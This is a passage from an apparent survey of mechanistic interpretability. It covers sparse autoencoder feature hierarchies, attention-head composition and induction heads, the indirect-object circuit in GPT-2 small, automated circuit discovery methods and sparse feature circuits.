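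The method computes the vector of each phrase in the normal way and then again with attention blocked, so that the words in the phrase cannot receive information from outside it. The distance between the two vectors shows how much the phrase depends on its context. For a sentence S and a candidate tree T, one adds up these distances over all phrases p in the tree:

C(S, T) = Σ_p d(vector of p in context, vector of p alone)

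A search then finds the binary tree with the smallest sum. If context changes the vector for "the apple" by 0.1 and the vector for "ate the" by 0.6, the search will tend towards a tree that has "the apple" as a phrase. The score for how tree-like the model is on this sentence is the average sum for random trees minus the sum for the best tree. The comparison with random trees is needed because a model whose vectors didn't depend on context would have a sum of zero for every tree, so no tree would describe it better than any other.

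Murty and colleagues applied this to transformers trained on three tasks. The models became more tree-like during training, and in some cases their best trees matched those of a parser trained on annotated sentences. More tree-like models also generalised better to new combinations of familiar parts, but this correlation across models does not establish that the tree-like computation caused the better generalisation.

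Still, this is better evidence about the computation than a probe can give, because blocking attention intervenes on the model itself. If blocking it hardly changes the vector for "the apple", the model built that vector without the rest of the sentence. The tree is less informative about how the model combines words, because it does not identify the heads that join "the" to "apple" or the rule they use.

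### Feature splitting and absorption

The nodes of a parse tree are words or phrases. To arrange concepts in a tree, researchers usually take the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and place general features above specific ones, for example "US state" above "Texas". The usual criterion for such a link is that the parent is nearly always active when the child is:

P(parent active | child active) > τ

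where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this criterion activation coverage. It works badly with ordinary SAEs because of two side effects of their training.

One problem is feature splitting, in which an SAE learns several narrow features and no general one. Cao and colleagues give the example of an SAE that has separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation. These child features then have no parent feature to link to. Splitting tends to get worse as the SAE gets larger.

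The other is feature absorption. Suppose the model represents a mention of Texas as w_state + w_Texas. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two active features to reconstruct this vector, but training favors using few. If the direction of the Texas feature becomes w_state + w_Texas, that feature is enough on its own, and the "US state" feature can stay off for Texas while still responding to every other state.

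Absorption removes the link between "US state" and "Texas" from the graph, since the two features are no longer active together. It also makes the parent's label inaccurate, because the "US state" feature doesn't fire on Texas. Interventions can fail for the same reason. Ablating the "US state" feature would have no effect on a text about Texas, even if the model relies on the general concept there, because that concept is now represented by the "Texas" feature.

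### SAEs with a built-in hierarchy

One response is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a sum, such as "corgi" = "dog" + "what makes a dog a corgi". Their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) has a layer of general features, and each of these has a small SAE of its own for the special cases:

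x̂ = Σ_j [ z_j d_j + U_j · SAE_j(D_j x) ]

The sum runs over the active general features, where z_j is the activation of feature j and d_j is its direction. D_j maps the vector x into a space of four or eight dimensions, where the small SAE activates at most one special case, and U_j maps the result back. A special case can be active only if its general feature is.

Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the vectors better than a standard SAE and showed less absorption. Its features also recurred more across languages. For the last token of a sentence, the eight most active features in English and French had about 3.8 in common on average, compared with 3.1 for the standard SAE. (These figures follow from the reported number of features that differed.)

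The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples, which contain several kinds of relation. A "marriage" feature has "engagement" and "divorce" below it, though a divorce is not a kind of marriage. "Bay Area" has "Stanford" below it, which is a place in the Bay Area. The architecture guarantees that parent and child are active together, whatever their relation.

Cao and colleagues show that activation coverage can produce badly wrong hierarchies. In their results, a feature that was active on 20 percent of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning counted as the parent of most of the more specific features. A feature that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as a child of one that responded to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", because the time feature was also weakly active on the party names.

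To exclude such pairs, they add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child is active and take its weights d* as the true direction of the child's concept. Both features must point that way:

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

The political feature fails this test because the direction for time has little to do with its concept. But the condition is not enough without activation coverage. A feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned more closely with the concept of Monday than the time feature did, presumably because of the shared letters.

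The Tree SAE is trained to satisfy both conditions. A child is switched off whenever its parent is off, and the upper levels are trained to reconstruct the vector as well as they can without the lower ones. Cao and colleagues trained it on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features in two or four levels. They sampled parents and checked whether parent and child were both among the five features closest to the child's true direction. More pairs passed this test with the Tree SAE than with the other SAEs they tried, but some pairs still failed, and many features never became active.

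### Features with several parents

A tree gives each feature a single parent, but many concepts need more. "Governor of Texas" is a special case of "governor" but also belongs under "Texas". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a feature have any number of parents. Its adaptive graph SAE evaluates each possible set of parents as a whole. All the parents must be active when the child is, and together they must approximate what the child contributes to the reconstruction. The child must also add something that its parents lack, and no smaller or alternative set may do about as well. The graph then guides further training, which moves absorbed content back from children to parents, and the method then rebuilds the graph.

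Shen and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data with 24 known features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The method got the parents right for all 24. The Tree SAE found the right parent for two of the eight features with exactly one parent. A standard SAE recovered all 24 features perfectly, but it has no graph and so does not show how the features are related.

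In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, about 65 percent of the features had neither parents nor children. Another 5,421 had one parent and 1,670 had several. One feature with several parents responded to appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents responded to appeals in court, the word "appeal" and related words, and the parties in a case. All three parents were active on 91 percent of the tokens where the child was. The child was active on 99 percent of the tokens where all three parents were, but on no more than 38 percent of the tokens where any given parent was. This is close to composition in the sense of the first section, because the combination of general parts picks out a specific concept.

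To compare methods, Shen and colleagues tested whether each relation held up on new data, whether the child feature added information, and whether a language model rated the relation as sensible based on the features' labels. Of the adaptive graph SAE's relations, 69.6 percent passed all three tests, followed by 51.1 percent for Luo and colleagues' tree-structured SAE and 40.6 percent for a graph built afterwards from a standard SAE. The Tree SAE reached only 18.8 percent, although it had performed best in its own paper's tests on a different model.

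However, the adaptive graph SAE selects its relations by criteria that resemble the first two tests. The language model's judgement is more independent of those criteria, and it gives the adaptive graph SAE a smaller lead. The language model accepted 76.9 percent of the adaptive graph SAE's single-parent relations, compared with 69.1 percent for the graph drawn from the standard SAE.

### A comparison on images

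Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six existing types of SAE. They required that a child concept be more specific than its parent and that siblings resemble each other. They also required that a parent be active whenever its child is, usually at least as strongly, and that the two activations rise and fall together. For example, "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is.

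They trained the SAEs on the activations of models that process images. For all types except the H-SAE, which has a graph already, they linked features by how often one was active given the other, using half a million samples to build the graphs and another half a million to test them. For the image model CLIP, the graphs had these sizes on average:

| Type of SAE | Features in the graph | Links | Features at depth 3 or more |
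|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE (features in separate groups) | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct its input several times, using more features each time. The sixth type produced no links. Only one design had a hierarchy with many features beyond the first two levels, and even there the difference between general and specific features was clear only at the top.

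The standard SAE did surprisingly well at organizing features by meaning. Child features were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But when a parent and child were both active, the parent's activation weakened as the child's grew stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but still showed soft absorption.

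The H-SAE met the requirement that an active child has an active parent, because its design enforces it. But its children were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning. Its inventors had tested it on text, so this result may not carry over to language models. It does show that an SAE's hierarchy can meet the requirement perfectly and still make no sense.

Some of the odd links were accurate descriptions of the model. One SAE placed swimming pools and billiard tables under a common concept "pool". CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, apparently represents the two similarly because they share a word. In another case, angels were grouped with birds, probably because of their wings. Removing such links would make the taxonomy more sensible but the graph less faithful to the model.

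### Co-occurrence and mechanism in one set of concepts

All these hierarchies arrange a single layer's features by when they are active. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) also add links between layers. They ran a Gemma 2 model on a biology textbook and kept only features with a clear biological meaning, using history and geology textbooks to filter out features that respond to textbook prose in general. They built two graphs from the remaining features.

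In the co-occurrence graph, the weight between features a and b is the number of text units in which both are active, divided by the number in which at least one is:

J_ab = n_ab / (n_a + n_b − n_ab)

If a "chloroplast" feature is active in 40 sentences, a "sunlight" feature in 30 and both in 20, the weight is 20 / 50 = 0.4 in both directions. The mechanism graph has arrows from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. An arrow is strong if some transcoder feature between the layers reads from the source, is active on the given text and writes towards the target.

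Both graphs use the same set of concepts, so they can be compared. Chloroplasts and sunlight may co-occur simply because the textbook explains them together. An arrow between them in the mechanism graph would be a reason to suspect that the model also uses one to compute the other. But the two kinds of evidence overlap, because an arrow gets weight only if its source and target are both active on the same token. The weights also count only positive contributions. Winnicki and colleagues describe the weights as local linear approximations that do not fully account for the model's computation, and plan to supplement them with proper attribution.

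The main test was whether the co-occurrence graph reflected the textbook's organisation. Chapters on inheritance and the respiratory system, for instance, activated separate regions, and the sections within a chapter activated overlapping but distinct parts of its region. This is partly because the filtering favoured features concentrated in particular chapters.

Concept graphs can also be built without activations. In *DecompressionLM*, Hong and You (2026) asked models to list concepts from a field such as US law, sampled thousands of lists and linked each concept to the next one on its list. This gave 384 concepts for Qwen2.5 7B. Compressing the model's weights to four bits raised the number to 1,052 with one method and reduced it to 55 with another. Such a graph shows which concepts a model tends to list after which others, but not how it produces the lists.

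### Decoded structure and used structure

There is some evidence that models use the parse trees that probes find. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) took ambiguous sentences and changed the vectors inside BERT-based models until a structural probe decoded a different parse, then ran the remaining layers on the changed vectors. In some of the models, the predictions shifted in the way the new parse would suggest, as one would expect if later layers used the tree.

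The corresponding question is harder to pose for concept hierarchies. An SAE computes "US state" and "Texas" from the same vector at the same layer, so neither is an earlier step in the model's computation. In the H-SAE and the Tree SAE, switching off the parent switches off the child, but only because of a gate that the SAE has and the model lacks. If a researcher removed the "US state" direction from the residual stream, the SAE might stop detecting Texas while the model still answered "Austin".

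Shen and colleagues intervened on the model using features for the 26 possible first letters of a word. Removing the most relevant feature lowered the corresponding output score by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for a standard SAE, and adding it also had a stronger effect. The features therefore affect the model's output rather than only labeling patterns in the data. But these experiments changed one feature at a time, so they didn't test whether the links in the graph are correct.

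One could test the links by treating "Texas" as the sum of a general part and a specific part. Replacing the specific part with California's should change the model's answer for the capital to Sacramento but not affect answers that hold for any state, such as whether the place has a governor. Removing the general part should affect those answers, even for states that the researcher did not use to find it. If the model instead stores the fact about governors separately for each state, removing the general part would not affect the answer about governors, even though the hierarchy would look the same.

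## Circuits made of attention heads and layers

Research on circuits looks for links where a later step of the computation uses the result of an earlier one. The concept hierarchies of the previous section cannot show these links. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that is said to carry out a given behaviour, and its nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs.

### How one head feeds another

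A head can receive an earlier head's output through its query, key or value, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Output that enters the query affects what the later head attends to from the current position. Output that enters the key affects how much attention a position attracts, and output that enters the value affects what the later head copies from that position.

The weights determine how strongly two heads can interact. Write W_OV¹ for the OV matrix of the earlier head, and W_QK² and W_OV² for the matrices of the later one. Because the earlier head adds its output to the residual stream, the later head receives it through three products:

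- query: (W_QK²)ᵀ · W_OV¹
- key: W_QK² · W_OV¹
- value: W_OV² · W_OV¹

The composition score measures the size of such a product relative to the sizes of its two factors. For the key it is

score = ‖W_QK² · W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ · ‖W_OV¹‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If both matrices had rank one, this would be the cosine (ignoring its sign) of the angle between the direction the earlier head writes to and the direction the later head reads from. Real heads use many directions, which makes the scores smaller. Two heads that use the same 64 directions equally strongly score 0.125. If each head used 64 random directions in a stream of 768 dimensions, they would score about 0.036, so even unrelated heads do not score zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the score expected for random matrices.

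Computing the score requires no text. The score shows which heads are wired to communicate, but not whether they do on a given prompt.

V-composition is the simplest of the three. If the attention patterns A¹ and A² are fixed, the two heads together act like a single "virtual" head with the pattern A²A¹ and the OV matrix W_OV²W_OV¹. Attention rollout also multiplies patterns, but it leaves out the OV matrices and treats the patterns as given, whereas earlier heads can change later heads' patterns through Q- and K-composition.

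### The induction head

The best understood case of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Given "Lake Travis was calm. At dawn, Lake", it raises the score of "Travis". This takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of "Travis", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds a vector to the stream that encodes "the word before this one was Lake".
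2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key at "Travis" from this vector. At the second "Lake", it computes its query from the word itself. The two match, so the attention score is high.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Travis" from there to the position of the second "Lake", where the model predicts the next word.

If the previous-token head puts all its weight on the preceding word, it contributes the following term to the induction head's attention score:

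x_Lakeᵀ · (W_QK² · W_OV¹) · x_Lake

The vector on the left comes from the second "Lake" and the one on the right from the first. For the mechanism to work with any word, the middle matrix must give high values when the two words are the same. A single-layer model cannot do this, because its key at "Travis" contains no information about the preceding word.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs and tested the explanation in two ways. First, they examined the eigenvalues of two matrices in these heads, one that should match words and one that should copy them. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix maps some combination of words onto itself, and a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive. Second, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens, repeated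 three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, even though knowing which words usually go together could not have helped.

This small graph explains why the induction head attends to "Travis". An attention map shows the high weight on "Travis" but not that it depends on the first "Lake". Replacing that "Lake" with "Fort" would remove the match that leads the head to attend to "Travis". The graph's nodes also have functions that one can state in a sentence and check on new text.

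The original diagram of this toy model showed too little composition because of a software error. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Larger models form induction heads in the same way, but they also have MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### A circuit for the indirect object

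Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a complete circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the prompts from 15 templates, varying the names, places, objects and the order of the two names. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 prompts. On average, its score for that name was 3.56 higher than for the other one, and they used this logit difference as the measure in all their experiments.

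A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together implement something like it:

| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | from "went" to the first "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | from the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
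| Induction heads | 4 | from the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | from the last word to the second "John" | Keep the name movers from attending to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | from the last word to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | from the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
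| Backup name movers | 8 | from the last word, mostly to the names | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching measures everything that a head affects, including what it affects by way of other heads. Path patching isolates a single edge. To test whether head h feeds the query of a name mover, one needs a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". The procedure is as follows:

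1. Run the model on both sentences and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, using the output of h from the second sentence and holding every other head at its original output. Record the query that the name mover would compute.
3. Run it on the original sentence once more, replace only that query, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Three heads stood out for raising the logit difference when the output was the receiver. Their average attention weight on the indirect object was 0.59. To check that these heads, called name movers, copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied the heads' OV matrices to the vectors of other names. The same name was among the five words that the result favoured most in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver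 led to the S-inhibition heads, and from there to the heads that detect the repeated name.

In this circuit, the induction heads' output gives later heads the position of the first "John", rather than predicting the word that followed it as in the toy model. Wang and colleagues did not establish how. A head's usual function is therefore an unreliable guide to its role in a particular circuit.

### What passes along an edge

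The edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover means that changing the S-inhibition head's output changes the name mover's query. The edge does not show what information that output contains. The output could contain the name to avoid ("not John") or the position to avoid ("not the fourth word"), and the graph would look the same.

To find out, Wang and colleagues constructed sentences in which only one of the two signals was wrong. They then replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with those from the altered sentences. The following formula approximates the results with an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference:

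logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Each signal counts as 1 if it is correct and −1 if it points to the indirect object instead of the subject. The name signal counts as 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. The measured logit difference was −0.99 when only the position was wrong, so the model on average preferred "John". It was 1.77 when only the name was wrong, so the model still preferred "Mary". The heads thus mainly pass on a position in the text. This position appears to be relative, since lengthening the beginning of the sentence made no difference.

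This experiment was possible because the researchers already had two candidates and could vary them separately. A graph of heads shows which components affect which others on a task, but not what concepts pass between them. In the Dallas example, it might show that some head feeds the last position, but finding out whether that head passes on "Texas", "Dallas" or "a place in the South" would require a new experiment on that edge.

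### How complete the circuit is

If the 26 heads explain the behaviour, they should produce it without the other heads. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average and measured the logit difference again. It differed from the full model's by 0.46, or 13 percent, so they report a faithfulness of 87 percent, which compares only the outputs.

The test left all the MLPs in place. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore not sufficient on their own, and the graph does not show what the MLPs do for them.

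Output faithfulness also doesn't identify a unique circuit. A smaller version with 13 of the heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the complete circuit. A faithful circuit can also miss half of the mechanism. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and needs only one, a graph with just one route will reproduce every output. The difference appears only when that route is removed from both the graph and the model, because the graph then fails while the model still succeeds.

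Wang and colleagues therefore define completeness as a comparison under damage. For a set of heads K inside the circuit C of a model M, the incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. It should be small for every possible K. There are far too many sets to try them all, so they tested random sets, entire classes, and sets that a search algorithm had selected to make the score as large as possible. The circuit did well on the random sets and the classes, where the version with 13 heads did clearly worse. But the search found sets with a score of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore predicts the effects of some interventions well and of others very badly.

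They also checked minimality, meaning that every head in the circuit makes a difference in at least some situation. For each head, they found a set of other heads to remove so that also removing this head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value. This rules out completely irrelevant heads, but 1 percent is a low threshold.

A prediction about new sentences gives the explanation better support. If the model discards names that occur twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. Inserting the same sentence about John instead lowered it to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also note that the S-inhibition heads attend to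 the second "Mary" in such sentences, a behavior their analysis does not cover.

### Self-repair and the choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the behaviour to break down. Other heads had changed their output to compensate. Some that had little effect before now copied the name, and one of the negative name movers began to contribute towards the right answer. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspect that it results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

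Self-repair is a serious problem when finding edges by ablation. A reader who saw only the 5 percent figure would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they supply most of the answer when the model is intact. Path patching avoids this mistake by holding the other heads at their original outputs, so they cannot compensate. It measures what a head contributes directly in the normal run, while ablation measures how much worse the model would do without that head. A dependency graph for an intact model needs the direct edges, but it must also include the backup heads to predict what happens after an intervention.

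The result also depends on what replaces the missing output. Setting it to zero gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output as a constant. Using the average keeps that constant and removes only what varies between sentences, but the result then depends on which sentences are averaged. One name occurs twice in every sentence of the task, so an average over these sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, and using it to replace a duplicate-token head's output would remove too little. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged separately for each template, so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

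These choices are sensible, but the 87 percent depends on them as well as on the circuit. It measures how well 26 heads distinguish the two names in 15 templates when the remaining heads supply everything that sentences with three names have in common. With a different average, the same heads could get a different score, and a search could return different heads.

### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can interact through the query, the key or the value. Testing all these connections by hand is impractical, and larger models have many more. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that runs the patching experiments automatically. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, ACDC represents the model as a graph of heads and MLPs and works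 backwards from the output. At each edge, ACDC replaces the activation passing along it with one from another prompt. If the output barely changes, it deletes the edge and continues with the smaller graph. The usual measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become less similar. The number of edges that remain depends on how much change the researcher tolerates.

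Deleting edges one after another can hide redundancy. If a model had two separate routes to the answer, ACDC would delete whichever it tested first, because the output would stay the same without it. It would keep the other route, because the output would then depend on it.

ACDC is also slow, because every edge requires a run of the model. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. If a is the activation in the original run, a′ the one from the other prompt and L the measure of success, then

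change in L ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a shows how L responds to a very small change, and the formula assumes that this response stays the same for a large one. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), applying the formula to the whole model takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, computes this estimate for every edge and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute values, where k is chosen by the researcher. The method cannot use KL divergence from the original output as L, because that divergence is at its minimum in the original run, so its gradient is zero and every edge would get a score of zero. The logit difference doesn't have this problem.

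The linear estimate can be very inaccurate for attention heads. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions and scores the right one 6 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. If patching removes this lead, the weight falls to 0.5. But at a lead of 6, the softmax is almost flat and the gradient is only 0.0025, so the estimated change is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, when the true change is about 0.5. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that gradients could miss the role of the previous-token head, because an induction head that has found its match puts nearly all its attention on it, which leaves the softmax almost flat.

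A variant of edge attribution patching uses integrated gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful. It averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. In the example, averaging the gradients at leads of 6, 4, 2 and 0, with half weight for the two ends, gives an estimated change of 0.498, which is almost exactly right. Each additional point requires another backward pass.

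Researchers have mainly judged these methods by whether they find circuits already found by hand. Besides the indirect-object task, a common test is the greater-than task, in which a model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits for both tasks, but the original ACDC paper reports recovering most of the circuit in a language model and all of it only in toy models. Agreement with earlier work is also an imperfect standard, because the earlier circuit may itself be incomplete. The indirect-object circuit failed its hardest test of completeness, so an algorithm that found the missing heads would score lower for including them.

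These algorithms find edges faster, but researchers still have to work out what each head does and what information it passes on.

### Several functions in one head

The nodes raise a problem of their own, because a single head may do several things. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into smaller pieces. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum

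W = Σ_k σ_k · u_k v_kᵀ

Each term reads along one direction, writes along another and has a strength σ_k. The directions on each side are at right angles to one another. The QK matrix of a head has 64 such terms. To find out which ones a task needs, Ahmad and colleagues multiplied each term by a number m_k between 0 and 1 and trained these numbers to keep the output close to the original while making as many of them as possible small:

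loss = KL(original output, new output) + λ · Σ_k m_k

On the indirect object task, about 9 percent of the terms were enough to keep the KL divergence to 0.21, and accuracy on the version tested fell from 79 to 70 percent. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", about 3 percent of the terms were enough, and accuracy fell from 77 to 75 percent. Results were weaker on the greater-than task, where the model kept about 5 percent of its terms but had an exact-match rate of only 33 percent, compared with 77 and 86 percent on the other tasks.

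They then looked inside head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), one of the three name movers. One of its directions separated people from actions, with average values of +3.5 for names such as "Mary" and −4.4 for verbs such as "went". Another responded to names, and more strongly to the first mention than to later ones. In one sentence, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. The head's strongest direction responded to the first token of the text, whatever it was, with values 20 to 25 times as large as for other tokens. This may be related to the attention sink. The label "name mover" therefore describes only part of what the head computes.

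Splitting heads in this way brings the nodes closer to concepts, but the pieces may not be the right ones. Singular directions are always at right angles, while features in superposition overlap, so a feature may be spread over several directions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the directions correspond to meaningful steps, and that their masks do not establish the causal role of each direction. They came closer to showing a causal role in the pronoun task, where rescaling a direction reliably switched the prediction between "he" and "she". Because they studied each matrix separately, their method gives a finer list of nodes but not the edges between them.

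### When contribution and causal effect differ

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) compute the edges without any intervention. Their method uses the fact that heads and MLPs have the same form. Both compute scores, turn them into weights, and use the weights to add up stored vectors. In a head the vectors come from earlier positions, and in an MLP they are the rows of the output matrix, one for each neuron. If the weights are fixed at their values from the actual run, everything else becomes a sum, and any result can be divided among the components that contributed to it.

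The UNPACK algorithm starts with the score of the predicted token and passes credit for it backwards. At each head, it first divides the credit among the source positions according to how much each added to the head's output. It then splits each position's credit equally among the query, key and value, a choice the architecture doesn't dictate, and passes each third to earlier components in proportion to what they contributed there. This continues until all the credit has reached the input tokens. The resulting graph shows which components feed which, by what route, and which input tokens the prediction came from.

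Chen and colleagues tested whether UNPACK finds the edges that path patching had found for the indirect object. For each head in the circuit, they ranked all the earlier heads by credit, leaving out those in the first layer:

| Edge | Input | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Key | 10 | 48% |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
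| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

The S-inhibition heads rank first for the name movers' queries and much lower for their keys, as Wang and colleagues had claimed. Unlike attention maps, UNPACK also avoids giving the first token too much credit. The first token received the most credit on 32 percent of the prompts when Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weight alone, but on none of them when they also counted what each position added to the output.

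They left out the first layer because its heads receive a lot of credit on every prompt. To find out why, they compared each sentence with a control in which no name occurs twice. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, received 4.39 percent of the credit for the S-inhibition heads on the original sentences and 0.21 percent on the controls. Head 0.1 in the first layer, which Wang and colleagues also count as a duplicate-token head, instead rose from 10.82 percent on the original sentences to 14.65 percent on the controls. The first-layer heads seem to act like a constant input that later heads depend on whether or not there is a name to suppress.

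A component's contribution to a score can differ from its causal effect. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score on every prompt, and another adds 2 when a name is repeated and 0 otherwise. On a prompt with a repeated name, the first component contributes more. But replacing its activations with those from a control sentence without a repeated name changes nothing, while doing the same to the second component lowers the score by 2. Setting a component's output to zero instead lowers the score by 5 for the first and 2 for the second. A claim that changing A changes B is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what A is changed to.

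This also helps interpret the study's other main result. Across five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, UNPACK's scores predicted well how much worse a model would predict ordinary text if later layers no longer received a component's output, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. But that experiment subtracted the whole output, including any constant part, so it tested the kind of effect contribution should predict best. It doesn't show that the scores would predict the effect of swapping one name for another.

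Chen and colleagues recommend using contribution to find promising routes and interventions to test them. Comparing a prompt with a control helps to separate the constant part of the contribution from the task-specific part, but not every task has a suitable control, and they had none for the greater-than task. On that task, the groups of components identified in earlier work ranked among the top four when the first layer was excluded and around tenth or higher when it was included. Contribution alone could not show which of the components ranked ahead of them the task needed.

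## Attribution graphs made of features

A graph of attention heads doesn't show what information passes along an edge. In a graph of features, each node can have a label such as "Texas" or "plural subject", and an edge shows which concept affects which. Researchers have to train a second network to find the features, so the graph is only as good as the match between that network and the model.

### Circuits of autoencoder features

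Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. An SAE never reconstructs an activation x perfectly, so they wrote it as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) · v_i + b + ε(x)

where f_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE misses. These errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Both the features and the errors became nodes.

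The main test was how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. For pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", Marks and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if a single node took its value from the other prompt. Replacing a node's value this way is called activation patching, and they approximated its effect with integrated gradients. The circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose effect exceeds a threshold.

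To measure how faithful a circuit C is to the outputs of the full model M, they replaced every node outside it with its average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the preference for one verb form over the other and ∅ is the model with all nodes averaged. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to recover most of the performance, compared with about 1,500 neurons to recover half of it. But the comparison favours features, because each error node is an entire vector rather than a single number. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

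The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand did much worse. It covers phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". They set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to its end. The algorithm is sensible, but the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour, and some of its nodes are error terms that nobody can interpret.

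Features recur across related tasks. The circuit for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" shares more than 85 percent of its features with the circuit for relative clauses, although the grammar is different.

The labels were also accurate enough to be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by recognising gender. They inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On biographies of men and women in both professions, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The classifier's answer matched the person's gender in 54.0 percent of cases, down from 87.4 percent and close to the 50 percent expected by chance. They could not do the same with neurons, because almost none of the relevant neurons were interpretable.

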